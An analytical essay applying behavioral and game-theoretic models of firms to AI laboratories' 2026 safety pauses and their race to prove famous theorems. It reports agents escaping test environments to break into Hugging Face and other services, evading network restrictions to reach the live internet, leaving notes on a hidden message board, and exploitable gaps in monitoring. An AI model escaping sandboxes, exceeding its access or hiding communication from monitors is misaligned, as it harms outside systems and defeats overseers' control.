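Cyert and March described a firm as a coalition of managers, workers, shareholders, suppliers and customers who never agree on a single set of preferences. They bargain until the firm has a handful of targets everyone can accept, for output, inventory, sales, market share and profit, and some of these targets conflict. The sales department wants to promise customers whatever they ask for, while the factory wants long runs of the same product. The firm handles such conflicts by pursuing its goals in turn. It pleases customers until costs become alarming, then cuts costs until customers complain. Because nobody considers both goals at once, nobody has to decide how much of one is worth giving up for the other. The unitary model requires that decision, because a payoff of 3 for a mutual pause already combines safety, revenue and everything else at some rate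 of exchange.

Cyert and March called a firm's spare resources organizational slack, meaning whatever the firm gives its members beyond what it needs to keep them, such as generous budgets. Slack builds up in good years and hides conflicts between departments. The firm draws on it in bad years.

An aspiration level is the performance that an organization treats as good enough. When results fall short of it, people look for a remedy, starting near the symptom and near what they already do. They stop at the first remedy that seems to work, which may not be the best one. If it succeeds, it becomes a routine that the organization follows until the next shortfall.

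Routines can be regular enough for an outsider to copy. Cyert and March wrote down the pricing rules of one department in a large store and used them to predict its prices. Their predictions were correct to the penny for 188 of 197 ordinary prices, 56 of 58 sale prices and 140 of 159 markdowns, without estimating which price would bring the most profit.

Aspirations also move with experience. In its simplest form the rule is

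new aspiration = a × old aspiration + (1−a) × latest result,

where a is a number between 0 and 1. A firm with a high a changes its standards slowly, and one with a low a soon accepts whatever has been happening lately. Cyert and March's own version had a third term, for the results of comparable organizations.

Later researchers tested these ideas on firms' records. Henrich Greve (1998) found in *Performance, Aspirations, and Risky Organizational Change* that American radio stations became less likely to change their programming as their audiences rose above their aspiration levels. In *Aspiration Performance and Railroads' Patterns of Learning from Train Wrecks and Crashes*, Joel Baum and Kristina Dahlin (2007) studied accident costs at the largest American freight railroads from 1975 to 2001. Railroads learned mainly from their own experience when their accident rates were close to their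 aspiration levels. As the rates moved away from those levels, the railroads learned less from their own experience and more from that of other railroads. OpenAI likewise turned to outside evaluators after its worst incident.

NASA's specifications did not allow the space shuttle's fuel tank to shed debris, but foam came off it on more than 80 percent of the 79 missions for which the Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) had pictures. Because the shuttles kept returning safely, managers came to treat the foam as a maintenance problem. In 2003 a piece of foam destroyed Columbia and killed seven astronauts.

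### A laboratory that gets used to incidents

Suppose a laboratory initially tolerates 2 incidents a quarter and pauses when the count exceeds its tolerance by at least 1. It has 4 incidents every quarter and adjusts its tolerance by the updating rule with a = 0.5.

| Quarter | Incidents | Tolerance | Excess | Does it pause? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 2 | Yes |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 1 | Yes |
| 3 | 4 | 3.5 | 0.5 | No |
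| 4 | 4 | 3.75 | 0.25 | No |

The laboratory pauses twice and then stops pausing, although its models are as dangerous as before. Nobody has argued for a change of policy, and the payoffs have not changed. If a pledge to pause after "too many" incidents lapsed this way, it would contradict prediction 7.

The excess is multiplied by a each quarter. With a = 0.9, the same laboratory would pause seven times before it got used to 4 incidents. If incidents rose by one each quarter, from 4 to 5 to 6, its tolerance (with a = 0.5) would rise from 2 to 3 to 4, and it would pause every time. A laboratory like this responds to rising danger but eventually stops responding to a high, steady level of it.

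Comparison with rivals can speed up the drift, because trouble at other laboratories can make a laboratory's own record look normal. Suppose the laboratory gives 50% of the weight to its old tolerance, 25% to its own latest count and 25% to the average count at other laboratories, which is 6. After one quarter its tolerance is 3.5, so it pauses only once.

### What OpenAI stopped, and for how long

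In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that they also entered four other services. OpenAI described its response a month later in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The company immediately stopped its most capable models from running in research clusters where they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more limited way to execute code, then decided case by case which other work could resume.

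The company also halted reinforcement learning (training by trial and error with rewards) on its latest models intended for release for two weeks. It used the time to strengthen and attack its research environments and to extend its monitoring. Other research and product work continued. Forlini called it the first time OpenAI had paused any development over safety.

On 7 August OpenAI restricted work on an unreleased model, Astra, this time because of test results. It could not rule out that Astra had reached "Critical", the top level of its Preparedness Framework, at which a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. Every earlier model had been at least one level lower (Constantin, *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk*, 2026). The framework required OpenAI to slow Astra's development until it had suitable safeguards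 (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026), so the company paused any Astra work that did not meet its stricter security rules. Altman wrote that it needed "a little longer", adding "hopefully not too long" (The Straits Times, *OpenAI pauses AI model work amid cyber concerns*, 2026).

These restrictions had no single end date. Work resumed as engineers moved it to more secure environments, starting with safety research. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating but judged its safeguards good enough for release. Ten days later, customers were using Astra so heavily that OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan, as Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*.

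OpenAI held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run for longer. It said it was slowing down because of both the breach and Astra's test results, and it wanted more evidence about how its models behaved before scaling up. Smaller training runs and tests continued, partly to supply that evidence. The company restarted the large run on 28 August, after setting new safety and security requirements, but still held back some smaller experiments.

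The last halt was broader. On 20 September an agent that OpenAI had restricted to a stored copy of the web found a gap in the restrictions and reached a public chatbot on the live internet. OpenAI stopped that training run. It later extended the halt to all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). The company decided that it would resume only after confirming that it had closed the gap and attacking the system again to look for others. Work on weaker models could continue.

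News of the wider halt came on 25 September, hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal government websites. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported that the company expected to "hit pause" again. Training resumed on 1 October. By then, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI had cut off internet access, set teams of agents to try to escape, and fixed the flaws they found. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) put the halt at 11 days, counting from the incident, but the wider halt began later and was shorter.

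### What rivals did, and what the pauses cost

On 14 August Anthropic said that its most capable models would need no pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. OpenAI announced its own pause four days later. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) described this as a reversal of the companies' usual roles. But on 1 September Anthropic disclosed that it had paused some training too.

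Anthropic's models had also entered outside systems during tests. After disclosing three such incidents in July, Anthropic suspended outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and stopped its riskier kinds of reinforcement learning for several weeks. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams stopped developing new features, as Axios reported in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Fortune (2026) noted that each company had built a system to catch dangerous behaviour while a model was still running.

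The two leading rivals were therefore both holding back some training at roughly the same time, but neither had made its restraint depend on the other's. Anthropic did not announce its pause until most of the training had resumed. In September, OpenAI seems to have stopped alone. Altman had talked to staff about slowing down jointly with rivals, but Condon described no matching halt elsewhere, and President Trump said the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

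OpenAI wrote in August that its new security standards had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research". Experts told Forlini that the computing power for investigating the breach had probably cost between $4 million and $15 million, which is small for a company of OpenAI's size. The lasting demand on computing power came from monitoring, which used an extra amount equal to about 20 percent of the model use it covered. Altman and Greg Brockman wrote in OpenAI's November essay, *People must remain in control of the future*, that the September halt had come "at a real competitive cost" (quoted in The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point*, 2026). They had an interest in saying so, since the essay asked rivals to accept limits too.

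Pausing may have set OpenAI back less than it seems, because continuing could also have slowed the company by driving researchers away. Several senior safety staff had recently left, including Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would have left if OpenAI had not paused.

### Alarms that speed a laboratory up

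Falling behind a rival is also a shortfall, but it has produced the opposite response. In December 2022, about three weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the New York Times reported that Google's managers had declared a "code red". Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, moved teams onto AI products, and Google announced its Bard chatbot in February 2023. In December 2025, shortly after Google's Gemini 3 beat OpenAI's models on many tests, Altman declared a code red in a memo to staff. He told them to concentrate on improving ChatGPT and postpone other projects, including advertising and shopping agents. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 later that month.

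Cyert and March's third term, the results of comparable organizations, fits these code reds well. In December 2022, a competitor suddenly changed what counted as good enough for Google, even though Google's search business had not collapsed. But race models can also explain the speed-ups, because weaker teams take more risk in the model by Armstrong and his co-authors. The code reds are therefore poor evidence for choosing between the theories.

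The behavioral theory helps explain how one company could raise alarms about both competition and safety within nine months. The company may have responded to whichever target it had most recently missed, without changing its mind about how much safety to trade for speed. If so, an incident is most likely to lead to a pause when no rival has just pulled ahead, and a laboratory that faces both at once might respond to either. OpenAI kept its largest run on hold for two weeks after Anthropic said it had no need to pause, so competition did not override OpenAI's safety concerns on that occasion. But Astra was a very strong model, and OpenAI may not have felt behind.

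### Prediction 1: a lone pause that costs ground

According to prediction 1, no laboratory pauses alone if it would lose ground by doing so. If Altman and Brockman are right that the September halt set OpenAI back against its competitors, the halt is a counterexample, though a small one because it was so short. Suppose a period in the two-laboratory game lasts a quarter of a year, and pausing for the whole quarter while B continues lowers A's payoff by 1. If the loss is proportional to time, a two-week pause lowers it by 2/13, or about 0.15. Suppose also that another breach would lower A's payoff by 2, through lawsuits, lost customers and departing staff. The pause is then worthwhile if it reduces the chance of a breach by about 8 percentage points or more.

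Even a selfish, perfectly unitary laboratory could accept that bargain. A year-long pause would be very different, because it would lower A's payoff by 4 and give B time to build a lead. OpenAI's conduct is a reason to restate prediction 1 as a claim about long pauses, or pauses whose benefits go mostly to other people, but it gives little reason to expect either kind.

### Prediction 4: danger, or news of danger

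Prediction 4, that greater danger makes pauses more likely, looks stronger after these events than it did in theory. Tan objected that a laboratory gains no safety from restraint if its rival will cause the catastrophe anyway. That objection hardly applies to the danger OpenAI faced in July. Its own agents had broken into another company, and nothing a rival did could affect whether they did so again. But for the same reason, the pauses tell us little about how a laboratory would respond to a danger that everyone shares.

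The danger also began well before the pauses. OpenAI staff said at a conference in August that the agents had been leaving one another notes on a hidden message board for months before the breach. A company cannot respond to a danger it has not noticed, so prediction 4 has to be about the danger a laboratory knows about. A defender of the rational model would add that laboratories learn about danger from incidents. On this reading, OpenAI learned in July that its controls were worse than it had thought, so it changed its plans.

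The earlier numbers can be used to compare the two readings. Suppose a second laboratory does not know whether its models are fairly safe, with an average of 2 incidents a quarter, or dangerous, with an average of 4. It initially considers the two equally likely, and it pauses whenever it puts the chance that its models are dangerous above 60 percent. If incidents occur independently and at random, a quarter with exactly 4 of them is about 2.17 times as likely when the average is 4 as when it is 2. Bayes' rule then gives the following.

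| After a quarter with 4 incidents | Chance that the models are dangerous | Does the learning laboratory pause? | Does the laboratory with drifting tolerance pause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 68% | Yes | Yes |
| Second | 82% | Yes | Yes |
| Third | 91% | Yes | No |

Both theories predict that a laboratory will pause twice, and their predictions differ only at the third quarter. By Condon's count, OpenAI had halted development twice by late September, so its record covers only the period in which the two theories agree.

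Some details support the learning explanation. On the day OpenAI announced the September halt, Altman wrote that the Hugging Face breach was still the most severe event the company had seen. So a milder incident led to a broader halt, whereas a laboratory that was getting used to incidents should have reacted less. OpenAI also said that the incident had exposed a gap in its controls. Its safety case for the training run had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would catch any attempt that succeeded. However, the halt came during a week of embarrassing news about government websites, so public pressure may explain some of its breadth.

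OpenAI restricted Astra on the basis of test results, before the model had caused any harm. The company had written the Critical threshold years earlier, and crossing it triggered steps that the framework already prescribed. Cyert and March would have called this a routine, but writing a routine that works before an accident still required foresight.

Other details fit the behavioral theory better. Each time, OpenAI looked for a fix close to the symptom. After July it strengthened the isolation of its test environments and monitored its agents more closely, but two months later an agent got out through a gap in the network restrictions. The company cut off internet access only after that. It ended the pauses when new controls were in place and had withstood attack, and it published no estimate of the remaining risk. Before the September halt, OpenAI had also disclosed six other cases of "unexpected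 or concerning" behavior by its agents, and Condon mentions no halt over those. OpenAI evidently tolerates some incidents, as any laboratory running many agents probably must.

OpenAI told reporters in August that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) carried a similar statement. The claim is reasonable for the work on Astra, which had no part in the breach, but it is hard to reconcile with the earliest measures, which OpenAI itself says it took immediately after the incident.

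### What would settle it

The most direct test would be how OpenAI responds to a third and fourth incident of about the same seriousness. It is probably learning if it halts training each time until it has new evidence of safety, and probably becoming more tolerant of incidents if the halts get shorter while the incidents remain as serious. The test needs a full list of incidents, including those that led to no pause, and some measure of how much work the agents did, since more agents will cause more trouble even if each is as safe as before. OpenAI began publishing such cases in 2026, and by late October it had told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents, according to Reuters. That figure includes both trivial and serious events.

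Shrinking pauses would still not prove that a laboratory's standards had drifted. A laboratory that was learning from experience might stop pausing because the incidents had turned out to be harmless, or because two pauses had left the count at 4 and it had concluded that pausing didn't help. In either case, staff should have made that argument in documents written before the decision. If the laboratory's standards had drifted, it would have no such documents or would have written them afterwards.

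Incidents at other laboratories are a cleaner test because the two theories predict opposite responses. If a laboratory learns from incidents, a breach by a rival's similar model is further evidence that its own may be dangerous, so it should tighten its controls. But if it judges itself against others, the same breach makes a higher number of incidents seem normal. August 2026 was a poor test because OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all disclosed breaches within about two weeks, so each was also dealing with its own. The response of a laboratory with no incidents of its own would be more informative.

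In October the evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported holes in OpenAI's internal monitoring, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions. A laboratory that cared only about information should take such a finding nearly as seriously as an escape, even though no incident came with it. OpenAI said it had patched the holes affecting its production safeguards, and Reuters reported no new pause. But the evaluators had done their review earlier in the year, and the summer's pauses may already have dealt with some of what they found. Anthropic's training delay later in 2026 followed no incident, which makes it harder to explain as a response to a shortfall.

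## The contest to prove famous theorems, 2025 and 2026: prestige and priority

Four days after OpenAI restarted its largest training run in August 2026, it began using a new internal model on some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Its researchers had heard rumours that someone had solved two of the Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million reward. *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (Mills, 2026) reports that the company set roughly 10,000 AI agents to work, spent "millions of dollars" and announced a solution to one of the remaining problems a week later. OpenAI did not intend to claim the reward.

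A company that spends more than $1 million on a prize it won't collect may want priority, the credit for achieving a result first. A laboratory that pauses while its rivals continue may lose that credit permanently.

### What a discoverer owns

Nobody can charge for the use of a theorem, as an engineer can for a patented engine. The sociologist Robert Merton concluded in 1957 that the only property scientists have in their discoveries is other people's recognition of their part in them. That is why Newton and Leibniz fought so bitterly over credit for calculus. Merton later collected 264 cases in which different people had made the same discovery, so there were many occasions for such disputes.

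In *Toward a New Economics of Science* (1994), Partha Dasgupta and Paul David explained why it works to reward the scientist who publishes first. Outsiders can't easily tell how hard a scientist is working, but they can see who published first. Society also gains little when someone makes the same discovery again. And since scientists have to publish to get the credit, the reward encourages them to make their knowledge public. But they may keep their work secret until they are ready to publish.

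It is hard to measure how much the runner-up loses, because people who lose a race often abandon the project and leave no record of it. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, avoided this problem by studying structural biologists, who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Journals require them to deposit each structure in a database, the Protein Data Bank, which usually keeps it hidden for two to six months until publication. Using the deposit and release dates, Hill and Stein identified 1,611 races between 1999 and 2017 in which separate teams deposited the same structure before the first was released. Most of the losers did not know they were in a race. Experience and prestige did little to predict who would win, so the difference between winners and losers is a reasonable measure of the effect of coming second.

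Being beaten to publication reduces a paper's citations less than scientists expect. The losing papers received 21 percent fewer citations than the winning ones, or 44 percent of the pair's total. The 822 structural biologists Hill and Stein surveyed expected a loss of 59 percent. They also put the chance of being beaten between submission and publication at 27 percent, but it was 3 percent in the data. The split also depended on reputation, with a highly regarded team getting 65 percent of the pair's citations when it beat an obscure one, and an obscure team getting only 46 percent when it beat a highly regarded one.

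Racing also affects the speed and quality of the work. A companion paper, *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025), uses what was known about each protein beforehand to predict how many citations its structure would attract, then compares proteins near the top of this ranking with those near the bottom. Proteins near the top were 60 percent more likely to be the subject of a race. Teams finished their structures more than two months faster, and those structures were about 0.7 standard deviations worse on objective measures of quality.

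To check whether promising proteins are simply harder to work on, Hill and Stein looked at federally funded groups that try to map as many kinds of protein as possible and publish only about a fifth of their structures in journals. In those groups, quality fell less steeply as promise rose, as would be expected if competition for credit caused much of the decline. In a survey experiment covering several sciences, researchers also worked faster and ran fewer checks when they believed a project was very competitive. Other teams later made up most of the lost quality in the protein structures, but Hill and Stein estimate that this work has cost at least $1.5 billion since 1971.

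These numbers may not carry over to mathematics. A mathematician who comes second could lose more than 21 percent, because a correct proof needs no confirmation, whereas a second protein structure helps to confirm the first. But a second proof may use a different idea, which mathematicians value.

### A prize in the pause game

Add a prize worth v to the two-laboratory game. In every period, one famous result is within reach. If only A continues, A gets the result and the prize. If both continue, each has an even chance, worth v/2. If both pause, nobody wins the prize and the opportunity disappears. Continuing while the other pauses now pays 5 + v, and a race pays each laboratory 1 + v/2, while a mutual pause still pays 3. The patience threshold becomes

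δ ≥ (5 + v − 3)/(5 + v − 1 − v/2) = (2 + v)/(4 + v/2).

At v = 2 the threshold is 0.8. At v = 4 it is 1, so no mutual pause holds, because even a very patient laboratory values the present somewhat more than the future. Raising the temptation payoff alone from 5 to 9 raised the threshold only to 0.75. The prize has a larger effect because it also increases the payoff from racing. At v = 4 each laboratory expects 3 from a race, as much as from a mutual pause, so the threat to resume racing no longer deters any laboratory from breaking the pause.

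This version overstates the incentive to break a pause in two ways. First, a theorem that nobody proves this month can still be proved next month, so a mutual pause may only postpone the prize. If the delay doesn't reduce the prize's value, each laboratory can still expect half of it later, and a mutual pause pays 3 + v/2. Second, the runner-up may keep some of the credit. Suppose A breaks the pause, but B soon finishes its own proof and gets 44 percent of the credit, as the losers did in structural biology. A's prize for cheating is then only 56 percent of v.

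| What happens to the prize | Threshold at v = 2 | Threshold at v = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| A pause destroys it; the winner gets all the credit | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| A pause destroys it; the runner-up keeps 44 percent | 0.76 | 1.00 |
| A pause postpones it; the winner gets all the credit | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| A pause postpones it; the runner-up keeps 44 percent | 0.51 | 0.53 |

Sharing credit alone does little to lower the threshold, because the laboratories together still win the whole prize if they race and none of it if they pause. Postponement lowers it much more. With both changes and v = 4, the payoffs are 5 for pausing, 7.24 for cheating and 3 for racing, so the threshold is 2.24/4.24, or about 0.53, close to the 0.5 of the original game.

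However, laboratories act on the credit they expect rather than the credit historians of science would later measure. If they are as pessimistic as the structural biologists, who expected the runner-up to get 59 percent fewer citations, they will expect a runner-up to keep only about 29 percent of the total credit. At v = 4, this raises the threshold with postponement from 0.53 to 0.59.

Postponement can also weaken a pause. The calculation assumes that a laboratory that cheats can take only one prize, but postponed problems accumulate. After three periods of a mutual pause, a laboratory that secretly resumes could solve four famous problems instead of one. The temptation to cheat therefore grows as the pause gets longer, and a pause that was safe at first may become unsafe.

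### From the Olympiad to Navier–Stokes

The public contest began in July 2025, when several companies tried unreleased models on the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for secondary school students. According to Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad*, OpenAI announced right after the closing ceremonies that its model had solved five of the six problems, enough for an unofficial gold medal, and Google DeepMind then announced the same score. OpenAI had asked former medallists to grade its answers. Google DeepMind used the competition's own graders and published its result two days after OpenAI. Hassabis wrote that Google DeepMind had waited out of respect for the organizers' wishes and the students.

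A two-day delay decided which laboratory made the headlines first, but neither gained much lasting credit over the other. They had the same score, and most people who remember the episode remember that AI won gold.

By September 2026 the laboratories were competing to solve research problems. OpenAI solved one about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Its model proved that a solution can "blow up", meaning the speed becomes infinite somewhere in the fluid after a finite time. Altman wrote that the company began the work after hearing rumours that Anthropic's models had solved a major problem: "We were curious if ours could do it too."

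Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had been working on closely related equations with Levent Alpöge, a researcher at Anthropic. The two published the night before OpenAI did. Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had learned about their progress and adopted their approach. According to Howlett's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, Sébastien Bubeck, a mathematician at OpenAI, denied this, saying "We did not use their prompt or models or proof". Howlett described the two methods as similar, while Altman thought they appeared different. OpenAI said it had not looked at the pair's data, but it could not rule out that anonymized data from their use of its products had helped improve its models.

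Mills reported that Buckmaster also accused Bubeck of wanting to keep Alpöge's name off a paper because Alpöge worked for Anthropic. If so, the two sides could not agree on how to divide the credit even though both had something to offer. *Navier–Stokes, AI and the future of research in mathematics* (2026), by an anonymous Belgian researcher, notes that Buckmaster himself was generous with credit. He traced the basic ideas to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had developed them over several years. OpenAI's paper listed only OpenAI as its author.

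Hill and Stein's finding about haste fits this episode well. Buckmaster apologized for the state of his own papers. He and Alpöge would have liked to spend weeks making them readable, but he said outside pressure had forced them to publish early. The proofs were correct, since the pair had checked them with Lean, a program that verifies each step, but the explanations suffered from the rush. A reader who wants to know why a theorem is true needs the explanation more than the verification.

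### Two proofs in four hours

On 23 November Anthropic released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, and OpenAI released its own about four hours later. Leslie Valiant conjectured this in 1979 as an algebraic counterpart of the better-known P ≠ NP. VP is, roughly, the class of polynomials that a computer can work out with a reasonable number of additions and multiplications. If the conjecture is true, some polynomials in the class VNP require more. The two proofs shared some ideas but differed at key steps, according to *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026).

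It was the second tie in a month. According to Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026), both companies had announced on 26 October that their models had disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a 27-year-old conjecture about the minimum time computers need to solve certain problems.

Two laboratories with models of similar strength might well solve the same problem in the same season, but they are much less likely to finish on the same day twice. One explanation is that a laboratory with a proof nearly ready publishes it as soon as it hears that a rival has published or is about to. This is a guess from the timing, and the companies may have had other reasons for choosing those dates, but it matches how OpenAI responded to rumours in September.

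The press largely reported both proofs together, so the four-hour lead was worth very little. This looks more like the bottom row of the table than the top one. Yet laboratories may hurry because they don't know in advance how long the gap will be. If it had been four months, most people would have thought of the theorem as Anthropic's.

The two companies also disagree about who should receive the credit. Anthropic's 70-page paper names only its model, Claude, as the author (Faisal, 2026, *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture*). OpenAI has signed its mathematical papers as a company. The scientists Merton described wanted recognition for themselves, but under either arrangement the title page omits the employees who built and directed the models. They can get recognition in other ways, since colleagues know who worked on what.

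### The people who hand out the credit

If priority consists of other people's recognition, those people can change its value. Mathematicians tried to do so in September. *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026) presents a declaration by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, including Tao. They accepted that AI could now solve major problems but objected to companies using those problems as benchmarks. They argued that a famous problem is useful because solving it has usually required new ideas, which other people then simplify, teach and build on. Companies that rush out a solution, they said, leave no time for a proper write-up or for citing earlier work. The medallists also warned that AI's ideas would never become fully alive without mathematicians willing to develop them.

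*Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) reports that more than 7,000 people signed the statement within a week. One response came from Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, who predicted that the objections would not age well. He wrote that mathematicians have changed their minds before about what counts as understanding, and that some human proofs already run to thousands of pages that nobody can fully absorb. He may be right about mathematics, but long human proofs usually came with years of explanation, and the medallists were objecting to the lack of it.

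How the laboratories respond to the declaration can show whose good opinion they want. They can be expected to slow their announcements and cite more carefully if they care mainly about mathematicians, but they have little reason to change if they care more about investors and customers.

OpenAI changed its approach when it announced three sets of results on 26 October, assigning each one to a group of outside experts. According to *杨振宁当年的遗憾，被OpenAI补上了?* (字母榜, 2026), these groups would check the proofs, explain them, look into what they owed to earlier work and decide how to release the material. One of the results was a proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, exists as a mathematical object in four dimensions.

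The Yang–Mills group of five confirmed the proof in November, but Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) complained in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that OpenAI had not properly credited the work on which the proof rests. The theorem that OpenAI first offered as a test was also "a bit too weak" to establish that the model had constructed Yang–Mills theory, so the group had to devise stronger tests, which the proof passed. A company that wanted only the approval of physicists would probably have dealt with both problems before announcing the proof.

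Four weeks later, Anthropic and OpenAI published their VP ≠ VNP proofs within hours of each other. Anthropic did not wait for mathematicians to read its proof. So the medallists seem to have persuaded OpenAI to treat some results more carefully, without persuading either laboratory to stop racing.

### Who should build AGI first

Proving a famous theorem is a minor prize next to building AGI. Emails made public through Musk's lawsuit show that OpenAI's founders were thinking about who would win the race to AGI before the company existed. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that humanity would almost certainly develop AI whatever anyone did. If so, he thought, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first", and he proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI". In February 2016 Musk wrote that it would be "really bad news" if DeepMind won.

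OpenAI's founders soon began to suspect one another. In September 2017, during a dispute over who would control a proposed for-profit company, Sutskever wrote to Musk and Altman on behalf of himself and Brockman. He worried that Musk could end up with absolute control over AGI, and reminded Musk that OpenAI existed to avoid an "AGI dictatorship". He told Altman, "We don't understand why the CEO title is so important to you."

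These emails are better evidence than public statements because the writers didn't expect outsiders to read them, although lawyers on both sides chose which ones to emphasize. The writers say a good deal about who should win and almost nothing about fame. Someone who wanted a place in history might choose the Manhattan Project as a comparison, but it is also an obvious comparison for a large scientific project with enormous consequences. Sutskever's question to Altman shows only that a colleague suspected him of wanting status.

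Wanting to be first affects a pause differently from fearing that the wrong person will be first. In the game with v = 2, where a pause destroys the prize, suppose each laboratory also loses 2 whenever the other wins. Each laboratory's payoff from a race then falls from 2 to 1, because an even chance of losing 2 cancels the even chance of winning 2. The threshold for a mutual pause falls from 0.8 to (7−3)/(7−1), or about 0.67, while the payoff from pausing alone falls from 0 to −2. Founders who fear a rival's victory therefore have more reason to want a mutual pause, and less reason to pause alone, than founders who want glory. In the race model of Armstrong and his co-authors, which has no mutual pauses, this enmity only adds to the danger.

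AGI is also a single prize, whereas there are many theorems to prove. Suppose a laboratory that cheats wins a single prize V and that later periods yield the usual 1. The threshold is then (2 + V)/(4 + V), which is 0.9 for a prize of 16 and stays below 1 however large V becomes. A patient enough laboratory could in principle resist even an enormous prize, as long as its rival could still punish it afterwards. But a laboratory that expects AGI to prevent its rivals from punishing it has no such reason to hold back. OpenAI's founders seem to have taken that possibility seriously, since they worried about dictatorship in their emails.

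OpenAI's 2018 Charter promised to stop competing with a careful rival and start assisting it, which seems like an attempt to avoid a contest for prestige and priority. In 2015, though, Altman had thought it important that Google not win.

### Is prestige just money?

The simplest objection to explaining the contest by prestige is that famous theorems are good advertising. Michael Harris, a mathematician at Columbia University, told AFP that laboratories were using mathematics "to attract investment" in "a competition to the death" (The Star, *Mathematicians say 'don't believe hype' on AI capabilities*, 2026). In Scientific American's *Mathematicians issue a major challenge to AI*, Daniel Spielman of Yale said of companies' papers about their own models, "It comes across as a bit of an advertisement." OpenAI presented its Navier–Stokes result as evidence of how quickly its systems were improving.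 A few million dollars is a modest advertising budget for a company of its size. Famous results also help with hiring, since many researchers would like to work where they are produced.

A laboratory's behavior after a rival proves a theorem first can help separate the two motives. A second proof is nearly as good as the first for advertising, because it shows customers that the model can do the work, but it is worth much less for priority. OpenAI published its VP ≠ VNP proof four hours after Anthropic's, and Altman's remark about whether "ours could do it too" suggests that he wanted to match a competitor. Both fit the commercial explanation. But in September OpenAI aimed its model at the problems it believed were still unsolved, even though repeating a rival's result would have been enough to show customers that it had kept up.

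The quarrel over authorship is also hard to explain by advertising alone, since few customers check who wrote a paper on fluid dynamics. If Buckmaster's account is accurate, Bubeck cared a great deal that one author worked at Anthropic, perhaps because a shared paper would have given a competitor part of the credit. Companies care about credit for commercial reasons, but mathematicians care about it too, and Bubeck is both a company employee and a mathematician.

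Money probably explains most of the spending. Prestige is more useful for explaining which problems the laboratories chose and what their researchers argued about.

### Credit for holding back

Restraint can also bring prestige. When Hassabis explained that Google DeepMind had waited at the Olympiad, he was claiming some credit for courtesy. If praise added 1 to each laboratory's payoff in every period of a mutual pause, the threshold in the harshest version of the game would fall from 1 to 0.83 at v = 4. Praise would have to be worth 3 per period, as much as the original payoff from pausing, to bring the threshold back to 0.5.

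Praise on that scale seems unlikely. Google DeepMind gave up two days and kept its medal, which is weak evidence of how people would reward a laboratory that gave up six months and had nothing to show at the end. Restraint can also draw criticism. The Yang–Mills group held back OpenAI's material while checking it, and was criticized so much that on 25 November it released everything it still had, marked as unassessed. Douglas and colleagues still thought a short, fixed delay was worthwhile, but wrote that the group applying such a policy should not set it.

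Another remedy used in science is to reduce the reward for speed. Some journals promise to consider a paper for a limited time after a competitor has published the same result. Leonid Tiokhin of Eindhoven University of Technology modelled such protection and found that it makes researchers less inclined to rush, though he called it "no panacea" in Lab Manager's *How to foster innovation in science*. Laboratories could agree, for example, to count any two proofs of the same theorem submitted within the same month as joint discoveries. That would remove the advantage of a four-hour lead, but it would not help a laboratory that paused for a year.

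### A bigger prize, or a different one?

According to prediction 6, a bigger reward for being first makes pauses less likely. The best evidence for the mechanism comes from the structural biologists, because the reward varied from protein to protein and teams hurried more when it was larger. But they were deciding how long to polish their work, not whether to stop.

The laboratories' record fits the prediction less well. OpenAI's September training halt began twelve days after it announced its Navier–Stokes proof, at the height of the contest, so an active race for famous results did not prevent that pause. Within four weeks of resuming, OpenAI had three new sets of results to announce, so the halt did not obviously make it fall behind either. A laboratory that loses one theorem during a short pause can still win the next, which makes the prize a weak argument against stopping for a week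 or two. This evidence does not show how the prize would affect a long pause, and there was no mutual pause for it to undermine.

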